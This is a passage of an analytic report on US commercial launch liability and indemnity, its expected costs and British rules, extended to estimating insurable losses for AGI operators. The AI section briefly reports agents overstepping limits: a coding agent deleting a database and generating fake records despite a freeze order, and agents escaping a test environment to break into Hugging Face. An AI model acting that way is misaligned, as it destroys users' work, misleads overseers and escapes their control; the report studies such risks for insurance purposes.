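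Suppose a commercial rocket carrying such a generator breaks up after lift-off. The licensee has the required $100 million of insurance, but the policy excludes radioactive contamination. Falling debris causes $50 million of ordinary injuries and damage, and contamination causes another $200 million. The insurer pays the $50 million. If the licensee certified the exclusion before launch, the government could pay the whole $200 million.

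If the licensee forgot the certificate, the ordinary second-tier rule would apply. The claims total $250 million, $150 million more than the required insurance, so the government could pay at most $150 million. Whichever company was liable would have to pay the other $50 million, even though its insurance was only half used.

Tolliver and colleagues do not apply the first-dollar rule to nuclear payloads, but a radiation exclusion seems to fit it. It is unclear, however, what counts as available insurance. Specialised insurers already cover nuclear power plants, and if one of them began to sell radiation cover for launches at a reasonable price, the exclusion would no longer qualify. The licensee would then have to buy the cover or bear the risk itself. The rule may also discourage anyone from developing such cover, since a launch company has less reason to pay for insurance when the government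 might cover the same loss for free.

Ordinary nuclear law may not fill the gap. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators buy insurance and share the cost of a major accident through an industry pool. Tolliver and colleagues doubt that the act fits launches, because Congress wrote it for power plants on the ground, and an accident in flight could spread radioactive material across several countries. Another law lets the government indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work, but its focus on national defence could exclude a purely commercial mission.

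The rule for damaged federal property is similar. According to GovInfo's *Acquiring United States Government property and services*, the Secretary may waive the government's right to recover its losses when a usual policy exclusion leaves them uninsured. If the plutonium contaminated a federal launch pad, the government might have to pay for the clean-up itself.

The second situation arises after the required insurance period ends, usually about a month after lift-off for an orbital launch. From then on, the government can pay from the first dollar up to the same inflation-adjusted $1.5 billion. Whether this applies presumably depends on when the harm occurs, not when the victim sues.

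If a spent rocket stage falls on a house after eight months in orbit, the policy may have expired, leaving the homeowner with a claim for, say, $700,000 that no required insurance covers. The government could in principle pay all of it, but it is hard to imagine the President sending Congress a compensation plan for one house. The launch company would probably pay the homeowner to avoid a lawsuit and bad publicity.

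The homeowner would also have to show that the licensed launch caused the damage. This should be straightforward if the debris is a piece of the rocket, but much harder if it is a fragment from a collision between a stage of that rocket and an old satellite.

### Willful misconduct

The government does not pay for harm caused by willful misconduct. The statute applies this exclusion to misconduct "by the licensee or transferee" (a transferee is a company that takes over a licence), but the regulation applies it to misconduct by "the party seeking payment".

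Suppose an engine maker knowingly ships a cracked engine and hides the test results from the launch company. The engine fails, and the victims win judgments against both companies. Under the statute, the government could pay both judgments, because the launch company, as the licensee, did nothing willfully wrong. Under the regulation, it could pay only the judgment against the launch company.

Suppose the launch company's own managers hid the crack, and a court also holds the satellite owner partly liable. The statute bars payment for everyone, including the satellite owner. Under the regulation, the satellite owner could still seek payment because the misconduct was not its own.

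A court would normally follow the statute where the two conflict. The satellite owner could then lose its federal protection because of something the launch company did in secret. This may not matter often, since a satellite owner that knew nothing about the engine would seldom be liable.

The bar on federal payment for deliberate wrongdoing has a good purpose, since licensees would have less reason to avoid such wrongdoing if they expected taxpayers to cover it. But it also penalises the victims, who lose the federal money even though the licensee may not have enough to pay them. Congress could instead have let the government pay the victims and then recover the money from the licensee, but the payment section of the statute contains no such provision.

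It also leaves willful misconduct undefined, as do the insurance regulation's definitions. Ordinary carelessness presumably would not qualify, because the second tier would be of little use if it excluded the most common reason for a company to be liable. Cases between carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing would be harder to decide. If managers knew that a valve had failed one test in ten and launched anyway to meet a deadline, lawyers could argue for years over whether they had been reckless or willful. The government would have a financial interest in a finding of willful misconduct, which would save it up to about $4 billion.

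### The gap in orbit

In 2012, insurers, launch companies and an outside expert told GAO that federal cover had a gap between launch and reentry. The second tier covers only activities that the FAA licenses. These include launch and reentry but not what a spacecraft does in orbit, such as docking with a space station or moving a satellite from one orbit to another.

A single spacecraft can therefore move in and out of federal cover. Suppose it launches under an FAA licence, docks with a privately owned station three months later and returns to Earth under a reentry licence. If it injures people on the ground during the launch or the return, the second tier applies. If it wrecks the station while docking, the federal government pays nothing, however large the loss, and the FAA's insurance requirement does not apply.

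Those interviewed disagreed about whether the lack of federal cover in orbit was a problem. Two launch companies saw no need for it, because visits to the International Space Station already had their own waivers of liability and suborbital flights never reach orbit. But the station's waivers do not cover damage to other spacecraft, and one insurer pointed out that a planned orbital hotel would have no connection with NASA and so would fall outside any regulation. That objection has become stronger as companies plan more private stations.

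Another insurer wanted the FAA to regulate the whole flight, so that everyone would know which party was liable at each stage. FAA officials said they might ask for authority over activities in orbit, though not over satellites. But GAO noted that licensing more activities would expose the government to more claims. In 2025, Tolliver and colleagues still listed satellite relocation and docking as uncovered.

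Collisions may be making the gap more important. In *NASA Artemis II highlights untested liability and emerging space risks*, Garlick quotes Denis Bousquet, head of space underwriting at the insurer AXA XL, who in 2026 described a growing number of satellite failures probably caused by collisions with other objects. He also warned that a single collision could set off a chain that damaged several satellites. His company sells insurance against such losses, so he has an interest in drawing attention to them, but satellite owners would also want to know who pays.

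They would not get a quick legal answer. The treaty requires proof of fault for damage in orbit, and it can be hard to establish which fragment hit a satellite, let alone who was to blame. Garlick also reports Bousquet's view that nobody has tested the treaty rules on a mission with several launching states. Those states could share liability to the victim's country and then disagree about how much each should contribute.

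### Claims so far

No claim is known to have reached the second tier. GAO reported in 2012 that no commercial launch worldwide had led to a third-party claim large enough to trigger government coverage. The FAA told GAO that insurers had not paid any claims for commercial launches by American companies.

There appears to be no equally direct official statement for 2026, but a federal payment since the last one would be hard to miss because Congress would have had to appropriate the money. A private settlement by a licensee of a claim above its insurance would be easier to miss, but is unlikely given the safety record SpARC cited in 2024.

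The largest losses in GAO's report come from government flights, which were outside the licensing system:

| Accident | Third-party property damage | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force launch failure, 2006 | About $30 million | Insurers, according to GAO |
| Space Shuttle *Columbia*, 2003 | About $1.2 million | GAO lists it among claims that insurers paid |

The *Columbia* figure is low for a spacecraft that broke up over the southern United States and scattered wreckage across a wide area. Most of the debris landed away from expensive property. The Air Force accident did 25 times as much damage.

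Both losses were well below the average insurance requirement in 2012, but the lowest requirement was about $23 million. If a licensee with that requirement had caused the $30 million of damage, about $7 million would have been left for the second tier. The first federal payment may therefore come from a fairly small accident involving a rocket with a low MPL, in which case Congress would have to go through the whole procedure for a few million dollars.

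More recent debris has caused little reported damage. In January 2025, SpaceX's Starship broke up during a test flight, and pieces fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The FAA confirmed one report of minor damage to a vehicle and no injuries. Another Starship broke up in March, and debris reached the Bahamas. Neither the repair cost for the damaged vehicle nor who paid it appears to be public, but the cost would have been far too small to reach the second tier. The United Kingdom could have brought a treaty claim against the United States, and SpaceX's required insurance would have covered that claim first.

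## Judging what the arrangement costs and what it changes

No claim is known to have reached the second tier, so its cost has to be estimated. Under the FAA's own assumptions, the government's expected cost is at most about $400 per launch. Launch companies say they need this coverage to compete abroad, and some economists argue that it makes the companies less careful, but neither side has much data.

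### The expected federal payment

Let *M* be the required insurance for a launch, *C* the federal cap and *L* the total of successful claims. The government pays nothing until *L* passes *M*, then pays the excess up to *C*. If Congress always provides the money, the average payment per launch is

expected payment = ∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, from *x* = *M* to *x* = *M* + *C*.

The integral adds up the chance that the government pays a first dollar, a second dollar, and so on up to the cap. No later dollar is more likely than the first, so

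expected payment ≤ P(*L* > *M*) × *C*.

The FAA sets *M* so that claims have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding it. With a cap of about $4 billion, the expected payment is at most $4 billion ÷ 10 million = $400. At the looser threshold of 1 in 1 million that the industry committee SpARC wants, it is at most $4,000. *More than a Wing and a Prayer* (Brennan, Kousky and Macauley, 2009) uses the same calculation with the original $1.5 billion cap and gets $150.

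| Launches and reentries per year | Threshold of 1 in 10 million | Threshold of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $4,000 |
| 113 (fiscal year 2023) | $45,200 | $452,000 |
| 10,000 (the most the government expects by 2035) | $4 million | $40 million |

The number of flights has probably grown since 2023, but even three times as many would cost less than $140,000 a year at the present threshold. Most launches should also cost far less than $400, because that figure assumes that every accident exceeding the insurance uses up the whole federal layer. In the hypothetical launch described earlier, with $90 million of insurance, the only accident exceeding that amount has a 1 in 100 million chance and would leave the government $210 million to pay, so the expected payment is $2.10.

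The $400 limit does not hold for every launch. If the MPL is above the $500 million ceiling, the chance of claims exceeding the required insurance is greater than 1 in 10 million. If it were 1 in 2 million, the limit would be $2,000. The calculation also leaves out first-dollar payments, such as those for contamination that the insurance policy excludes. A nuclear payload with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $200 million of such contamination would add $2,000. Claims from a large group of government staff working on the launch could also exceed the insurance more often, because the threshold for those claims is 1 in 100,000.

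### If the loss model is wrong

The calculation also assumes that the FAA's probabilities are right. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that claims would then exceed the insurance once in 10,000 launches instead of once in 10 million. The expected payment per launch is now at most

(0.99 × $400) + (0.01 × $400,000) ≈ $4,400.

More than 90 percent of that comes from the 1 percent chance of error. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to worry about errors in the model, including in its casualty cost, than about the accidents it covers.

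An error of this kind would probably affect many launches at once, because the FAA analyses them with the same software. If the true chance of a claim on the government were 1 in 10,000 per launch, the government could expect one about every 90 years at the 2023 launch rate, but about one a year if there were 10,000 launches annually.

The safety record is far too short to rule this out. By the earlier 3 ÷ *n* rule, ruling it out would take about 30,000 launches without a claim larger than the insurance coverage.

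Brennan and colleagues found it puzzling that launch companies lobbied so hard for a benefit worth $150. They suggested that the companies might be extremely averse to risk, or might believe the real danger was orders of magnitude greater than the government's estimate. Insurance prices help explain the lobbying. In 2012, liability cover cost up to 1 percent of the amount insured, and GAO estimated that a licensee with an MPL of $100 million could buy about $400 million more. That additional cover would have cost up to $4 million per launch, whereas the government's expected payment for the same $400 million is at most $40.

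Insurers charge for the cost of their capital, and they tend to add an ambiguity premium when nobody knows the probability of a loss. The second tier can therefore save a launch company millions of dollars even if it costs the government almost nothing on average. But part of the difference between those amounts may be a warning that the FAA's probabilities are unreliable, since insurers have their own money at stake and do not treat those probabilities as certain.

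### Competing with foreign launch companies

Congress created the second tier partly to help American companies compete with subsidised foreign ones. GAO compared the cover in 2012, taking the foreign figures from studies published in 2002 and 2006:

| Country | Where state cover begins | Limit on state cover |
|---|---|---|
| China | $100 million | None |
| France | €60 million (about $75 million in 2012) | None |
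| Russia | $80 million for the small Start rocket, $300 million for Soyuz and Proton | None |
| United States | The MPL, from $23 million to $267 million | $2.7 billion in 2012, about $4 billion now |

GAO concluded that the United States offered less cover because of its cap. This is true for a catastrophe, but American cover can start at a lower level of damage. If a licensee with $23 million of insurance caused $75 million of damage, the United States could pay $52 million, while France would pay nothing. Nobody had tested any of these governments' promises, and the American promise also depends on a vote in Congress.

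Launch companies told GAO that without the second tier they would buy more insurance and raise their prices. Their suppliers might charge more too. Several customers said they might switch to a country with state cover, because victims could sue a satellite owner whose payload had contributed to an accident. These claims are plausible, but they come from companies that benefit from the cover. GAO concluded that the effects of ending it were unknown, since nobody could say how much premiums would rise or how many customers would leave.

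Launch prices in the same report suggest that insurance was a minor factor. Two customers said that similar launches cost $40 million to $60 million in China, $80 million to $100 million in France and about $120 million in the United States. Another $400 million of insurance would have cost up to $4 million, widening a gap with France that was already at least $20 million. An unnamed American company was developing a rocket priced at about $50 million, which would change the comparison far more than a change in insurance rules.

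The federal cover in the second tier also existed throughout the American industry's decline and recovery. From 2002 to 2011, American companies carried out about 17 percent of the world's commercial launches, while Russia carried out 43 percent. American companies carried out none in 2011. By fiscal year 2023, the FAA was licensing more than 100 launches and reentries a year. The federal cover hardly changed in that time, so it explains neither the decline nor the recovery, though the industry might have done worse without it.

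The argument was still in use in 2025, when Tolliver and colleagues cited government warnings that limited private insurance could disadvantage American companies against rivals with unlimited state cover.

### Alternatives to the second tier

In its 2002 study for Congress, the FAA examined several replacements for the second tier. Launch companies could pay into a trust fund, set aside their own money, or jointly own an insurance company (a captive insurer). They could also issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The government could give tax relief for insurance, or support private insurers along the lines of proposals made after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

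The cost per launch of building a trust fund depends heavily on how many launches there are. Ignoring interest, collecting $4 billion over 20 years would cost about $1.8 million per launch at the 2023 rate, which is a lot for a small rocket, but $20,000 at 10,000 launches a year. An idea that looked impractical in 2002 may become affordable if the forecasts are right. Until the fund was full, however, someone would still have to cover any shortfall.

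The study also considered changes within the three tiers. Congress could abolish the federal tier, or make it permanent but lower its cap. It could also require each licensee to buy as much insurance as the market offers at reasonable cost, rather than only enough to cover the MPL. In 2012, NASA had a similar rule for contractors launching its science missions, but it capped the required insurance at $500 million and would refer any larger claims to Congress.

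For a licensee with an MPL of $100 million, NASA's rule would require another $400 million of insurance, which would add up to $4 million to the cost of a launch. If the FAA's model is right, the rule would save the government at most $40 and would not be worth the cost. If the model is wrong, the extra insurance would pay victims without a vote in Congress, so the case for the change depends on how much Congress trusts the model.

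GAO discussed the alternatives again in 2012 but did not analyse whether they would work. Congress has kept the second tier at every renewal since the FAA's study.

### Whether public cover weakens care

When someone else pays for part of an accident, a company has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. A launch company might skip a test, fly a less proven rocket or choose a route closer to a town if taxpayers would pay for the worst losses. Brennan and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in which the government also affects the danger. At the time, the Air Force ran most launch ranges and decided when to destroy a rocket that had strayed off course.

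In their model, the company spends *c*<sub>L</sub> on care and the government spends *c*<sub>G</sub>. Both kinds of spending change the probabilities of different losses. The best outcome for society minimises

expected loss + *c*<sub>L</sub> + *c*<sub>G</sub>.

But the company considers only losses up to the insured amount *M*, and the government only the excess, so each ignores some of the harm its own care would prevent. Under the paper's assumptions, total care therefore falls short of the best level. One side may partly compensate for the other. For example, the company may take more care if the government takes less.

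The paper's formula for the company's costs seems to leave something out. It counts losses from accidents smaller than *M*, but not the *M* that the company or its insurer would still owe after a larger one. With that amount included, the harm the company ignores is

the average of (*L* − *M*), counting zero when *L* is below *M*.

If we ignore the third tier, as the paper does, this is the expected federal payment. The conclusion still holds, but the effect is very small if the FAA's model is right. A safety measure that prevented every accident above the insured amount would save the government at most $400 per launch, so the company would wrongly leave out at most that much when deciding whether to pay for the measure. If the FAA has badly underestimated the danger, the amount could be thousands of times larger.

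The government's incentives may also be distorted in the other direction. Because it does not pay for the rocket or the satellite, range staff might destroy a straying rocket too readily. Tighter limits on how far a rocket may stray protect people on the ground but make staff more likely to destroy a rocket that could have recovered. Officials also fear public anger after an accident, which may make them careful whether or not the government has to pay.

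Brennan and colleagues acknowledged several replies to their argument, the first being that a company already has a strong reason to avoid losing its rocket. If a $50 million rocket fails once in 50 launches, failures cost an average of $1 million per launch, 2,500 times the limit on the federal payment. That loss is a good reason to build a reliable rocket but a weaker one to choose a safe route, because the company loses the same rocket whether the debris falls on a town or in the sea.

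Licensing covers more of that gap, because the FAA limits the danger to the public whatever the company would prefer. The first tier also helps, because a route near a town usually raises the MPL and therefore the premium. Insurers told GAO that they expected to charge more for new rockets than for established ones, and that they considered a rocket reliable only after 5 to 10 successful launches. They also considered whether the route crossed land or water. The objection still partly holds for accidents too rare to affect the MPL, because the FAA and the insurers have much less influence over them.

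The evidence on either side is thin. *More than a Wing and a Prayer* is a theoretical paper and does not measure how any company behaved. The insurers' statements suggest that premiums respond to risk, but they do not show that companies became more careful as a result. Almost every licensed launch has had federal cover, so there is no good comparison group. Experimental flights under an FAA permit have no federal cover, but they use different vehicles and follow different rules.

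Deaths from Chinese launches are weak evidence about the effect of state cover, because launching in China differs from launching in the United States in so many ways. China's state cover is unlimited, and according to news reports that Brennan and colleagues mention, rockets that veered off course there killed large numbers of people in the 1990s, though the Chinese government disputes the number.

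Under the paper's preferred solution, the government would cover all third-party losses if the company had taken due care, and none if it had not. This would give the company a strong reason to meet the standard, but the government would have to judge the company's care accurately after an accident.

### The British version

The United Kingdom has a rule partly like this. It copied the American method of calculating insurance but divided the loss differently. (Australia uses the method too. According to the Australian Space Agency (2023), ACTA, the contractor that later developed the FAA's risk profile method, wrote the first Australian version in 2001.)

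The Civil Aviation Authority's *Modelled Insurance Requirement Determination Process* and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on insurance requirements and liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2025) describe these steps:

1. The applicant lists the ways its launch could seriously harm people or property, as part of the safety case for its licence. The regulator checks the list and can challenge it.
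2. The regulator estimates the probability of each accident and its cost, using standard values for deaths, injuries and damage.
3. It combines the accidents into a curve like the FAA's risk profile, but measured in pounds instead of casualties.
4. It reads off the loss at a probability of 1 in 10 million. The applicant can submit its own modelling or appeal.
5. It writes the insurance requirement into the licence, lowering it if the market cannot provide that much. It usually sets the limit on the operator's liability at the same amount.
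6. If claims exceed the limit, the government pays the rest, without any cap.

The threshold is the same as the FAA's, but the values are much lower. The British regulator counts £221,000 for a death and £199,000 for an injury, based on average awards in British courts. It counts £1,843 for each square metre of buildings and a flat £250,000 for environmental damage. If the accident at the threshold caused 10 deaths and 20 injuries, the American casualty figure would be 30 × $3 million = $90 million. The British one would be

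(10 × £221,000) + (20 × £199,000) = £6.19 million,

or about a tenth as much. The regulator uses the same values for harm abroad, although it acknowledges that foreign victims might receive different amounts. The government would have to cover any shortfall. Unlike the FAA's $3 million, the British values come with a formal review after five years.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
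| Hazards in the calculation | Normally debris only | Debris, blast, heat and toxic release |
| Proof of fault by victims at home | Depends on ordinary liability law | Not needed by uninvolved people |
| Government payment above the insurance | Up to about $4 billion, if Congress provides it | Unlimited, as a legal duty |
| Operator's liability if the government does not pay | Continues without limit | Normally stops at the limit in the licence |
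| Conduct that removes government cover | Willful misconduct | Gross negligence, willful misconduct, or a breach of the licence or the law that causes the damage |

The last row resembles the economists' due-care rule. A British operator that causes an accident by breaking its licence loses its liability limit and can owe the full amount, so it has a stronger reason to comply than an American licensee. But the government also no longer has a duty to pay above the limit. Victims in the United Kingdom might then have to rely on an operator with £10 million of insurance and few other assets, while foreign governments could still claim under the treaty.

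British taxpayers also take on a risk that is harder to measure, because without a cap the expected payment depends on how large the rarest accidents could be. There is therefore no British equivalent of the $400 limit. European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports that the regulator set liability limits of £10.5 million in the licences it gave Skyrora and Rocket Factory Augsburg in 2025. If one of them caused £100 million of damage without breaking the rules, the government would pay £89.5 million. Virgin Orbit's 2022 licence had a limit of $250 million.

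Competition was a major reason for this generosity. The Department for Transport's *Liabilities & Insurance 2020* (2020) compared the modelled limit with unlimited liability and with a fixed limit of €60 million, the level in other European launch nations. It estimated that the modelled limit would cost £1.9 million over 14 years and the fixed limit £4.9 million, since a fixed limit can make operators of small launches buy more insurance than they need. The department rejected unlimited liability because insurers would not cover it and launch companies said they would go elsewhere. It assumed that no British launch industry would develop without a limit, so its figures can't show how many launches a limit attracts.

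The British rules also cover satellites in orbit, which the American second tier does not. The usual liability limit for a low-risk mission with a single satellite is €60 million. The UK government's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2026) states that licences will give the limit in pounds for applications received after 1 December 2026.

Since February 2026, the law has required every operator's licence to include a liability limit. The regulator had already put one in all three launch licences it had issued, so the change mainly reassures investors that a future regulator cannot leave the limit out. The change has not solved the industry's other problems. Virgin Orbit's only launch from Britain failed in January 2023, and by early 2026 no other company had attempted one. European Spaceflight reports that Orbex, which had been developing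 a spaceport in Sutherland, closed after failing to raise new funding.

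## Estimating a maximum probable loss for an AGI operator

A regulator applying the launch arrangement to an AGI operator would first need a loss figure that marks where the operator's insurance ends. An AGI operator is a company or contractor running artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The FAA gets its figure by simulating how a rocket could fail, predicting whom the debris would hit, pricing the harm and leaving out losses less likely than a set threshold. Each step has a rough counterpart for AI, but as of 2026 the data for most of them are missing.

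Most of the evidence comes from AI agents, which plan and act on a user's instructions with little supervision. An AGI would be more capable, so today's agents may be a poor guide to the largest losses it could cause.

### What counts as one event

A launch licence covers a defined activity, and separate crashes are easy to tell apart. An AI company runs many copies of the same model all day, for customers around the world. A regulator could license the release of a model, each customer's use of it, or a year of operation.

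For an AGI operator, it is more sensible to set the probability threshold per year of operation than per task. Suppose an operator's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day. If the regulator accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of an uninsured loss per task, as the FAA does per launch, it should expect one such loss every day.

The regulator must also decide which losses belong to the same event. Suppose criminals use a flaw in one model to steal $100,000 from each of 5,000 businesses, or $500 million in all, and the operator's policy pays up to $50 million per event. If the thefts count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million. If each theft is a separate event, it pays the full $500 million. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that insurers specify in their policies what ties losses together. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would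 gain from a larger market.)

Shared models also change the size of the loss at the threshold. Take 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure:

| How the failures happen | Average loss per year | Loss at a threshold of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $30 million |
| All together, from one flaw | $10 million | $10 billion |

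If the failures are independent, about ten businesses lose money in an average year. The chance that at least 30 do is about 1 in 4 million, and the chance that at least 31 do is about 1 in 12 million, so 30 losses is the most that meets the threshold. If one flaw affects everyone, all 10,000 businesses lose money in the same year. The maximum probable loss would still be $10 billion even if that flaw had only a 1 in 1 million chance of appearing.

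Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a shared flaw is a realistic possibility. Most application developers keep a backup model from another company, and the suppliers fix flaws quickly, which provides some protection. But at such a low probability threshold, these measures would reduce the maximum probable loss only if they made a widespread failure extraordinarily unlikely or limited how many businesses it could reach.

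### Listing the failures

A launch analyst knows a rocket's weight, propellant load and speed, which limit where debris can land. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that nobody can yet specify and bound the ways a general-purpose AI system could fail in an open-ended environment, as nuclear and aerospace engineers can for their systems. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and the paper found no consensus on what would qualify.

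An estimate can start from existing catalogues of AI failures and threats. Trout and colleagues sort agent failures into unreliable performance, pursuit of the wrong objective, security holes, and harmful interactions between agents. In one of their examples, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a working database and generated about 4,000 fake records after a user told it to freeze all changes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 55 threats in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, although they acknowledge that several overlap.

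A list like this is useful for setting insurance only if it includes the accident that determines the maximum probable loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time, so important scenarios are probably missing. A model can also create danger while working as intended. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

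The list would also go out of date quickly. The FAA lets a company reuse data for a rocket it has flown before. But Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. A failure analysis from January could describe a much weaker system than the one running in December.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that tries to make the search more systematic. Assessors trace how a system's capabilities, knowledge and access could each lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features of the system that would allow them. The method produces bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them. This reflects the uncertainty better than a precise number would, but the FAA's calculation needs a probability for each size of loss.

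### Finding the probabilities

In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents attacked outside companies without direct human instruction. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) states that none of these incidents caused reported damage. Hugging Face must have at least spent staff time containing the breach, but there appears to be no published cost.

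The incidents prove that agents can enter outside systems without being told to. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because there is no public count of comparable tests that ended safely. They also provide almost no information about how large a serious loss could be.

A public interest law group has sued OpenAI over the breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A ruling could help settle who is liable for such a breach, but an order to stop further attacks would not determine how much a breach costs.

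The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence. Suppose five operators had each run their systems for three years without one. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule used earlier for launches, the record would be consistent with a catastrophe rate as high as

3 ÷ 15 = 20 percent per operator per year.

**Evaluations.** Developers and researchers test whether AI systems can carry out harmful tasks, and these tests produce success rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of hacking tasks. The best scores it used for systems at the time were 55 percent on one set, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5 percent on the other, by an OpenAI coding agent. These scores date from 2025, before Mythos, and newer systems probably do much better.

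A success rate measures what happens when somebody sets the system a task. It leaves out how often criminals would try the same thing, how often an agent would do it unprompted, and what the victim would lose. Murray and colleagues estimate the missing quantities for criminal misuse and multiply them together:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

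An attack has several steps and must get through all of them, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. If there are five steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 95 percent, that rises to about 77 percent.

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $50 million a year. Better evaluations might confirm the 5 percent, but if the number of attackers could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the expected loss could still range from $5 million to $500 million.

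Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists for the numbers they could not get from evaluations. They approached 43, and nine agreed. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement, and that this way of asking is meant to reduce overconfidence.

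The nine experts covered only one of the nine attack scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the rest, the researchers used a language model prompted to answer as five invented specialists. The researchers also used the model on the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the risk were higher than the model's, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

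These models estimate the average annual loss, so even with perfect inputs they would not give a maximum probable loss. That average, like the FAA's expected casualties, reveals little about rare disasters. The spread around each result reflects how unsure the experts are about the average, not how often a loss of each size would happen. A modeller could adapt the simulation to produce individual losses, but would then have to ask experts about extremes that none of them has seen.

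Insurers already use cyber catastrophe models for events that hit many companies at once, such as an outage at a large cloud provider. Trout and colleagues cite work by Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies that estimates losses from such events. These models are probably the best starting point for estimating how harm would spread, because AI agents depend on the same infrastructure. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60 percent of the computing that agents use.

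These models cannot be used to estimate the probability that an AI agent starts the event. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual cyber risk methods assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable. Some of the published results also measure lost economic output, which in severe scenarios reaches trillions of dollars over five years. An operator would probably be legally liable for only part of that loss.

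### Who is exposed and what the harm costs

The FAA can use a population map to find the people a launch puts at risk. For AI, the regulator would first have to decide who counts as a third party. A customer that hires an agent resembles the satellite owner in a launch, since it has a contract and could agree to bear some of its own losses. A business that the agent breaks into resembles a neighbour whose house is destroyed by falling debris. Almost anyone with an internet-connected computer could be in that position, as could people who depend on a hospital or power grid that the agent disrupts.

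According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents share the same models, cloud services and tools, or how agents connect to one another. But an operator knows its customers and could find out what they let its agents do. Launch applicants have to name the facilities next to each hazardous operation. A regulator could similarly require an AI operator to list the agents that can move money, change software or control machinery, and the most damage each could do before somebody stopped it. The list would be useful even without a probability model.

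For deaths and serious injuries, the regulator could use the FAA's figure of $3 million per casualty, despite its faults. It would need new values for stolen data and interrupted business, which would probably make up much of the harm from a cyberattack. Trout and colleagues put the total loss from the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, of which $14 billion was for lives and $42 billion for property. A model that counted only lives and property would miss more than 60 percent of that loss. The regulator would have to estimate how much of the remainder a court would make an operator pay.

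The value assigned to each casualty hardly matters in the worst scenarios. Some experts fear that AI could help terrorists create a disease. Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone, more than 2,500 times the $4 billion federal layer for launches. Even if each casualty were valued at half as much, no insurance policy could cover such a loss.

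### The threshold and the chance that the model is wrong

Over a year with 113 launches and reentries, the FAA's launch threshold allows about a 1 in 90,000 chance that losses from any of them exceed its insurance. Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate "probable maximum losses" for AI catastrophes, including losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Those thresholds seem much less strict than the FAA's, but estimates would still be hard to support with the available evidence.

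A threshold means little if the model behind it is more likely to be wrong than the losses it excludes are to happen. The earlier calculation for launches limited the government's expected payment to $400, then allowed for a chance that the model was wrong. To put this in general form, let *p* be the threshold probability, *C* the size of the layer above the insurance, *q* the chance that the loss model is wrong, and *r* the chance that claims exceed the insurance if it is. Then

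expected payment ≤ [(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*] × *C*.

For an AI operator, all of these would apply to a year of operation. Keep the launch threshold and a $4 billion layer. If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and nothing is known about *r*, a cautious calculation sets *r* to 1:

(0.999 × $400) + (0.001 × $4 billion) ≈ $4 million.

Allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance of error therefore raises the limit by a factor of 10,000. The table shows how much the limit depends on the assumptions.

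| Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of claims above the insurance if it is | Limit on the expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $40,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Certain | $4 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | $4 million |

The fourth row is a worst case because it assumes that a catastrophe is certain if the model is wrong. But the last row gives the same limit under more plausible assumptions, which are a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong and, if it is, one very large loss per century. The human and simulated experts disagreed so much about ordinary ransomware that a 10 percent chance of error may be too low.

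Tightening the threshold to 1 in 100 million would hardly help, because the $400 in the first row would fall to $40 but the $4 million in the last two rows would stay almost the same. A regulator would gain much more by testing the model. For launches, analysts can at least check a simulation of falling debris against debris that has actually fallen.

### What insurers cover and exclude

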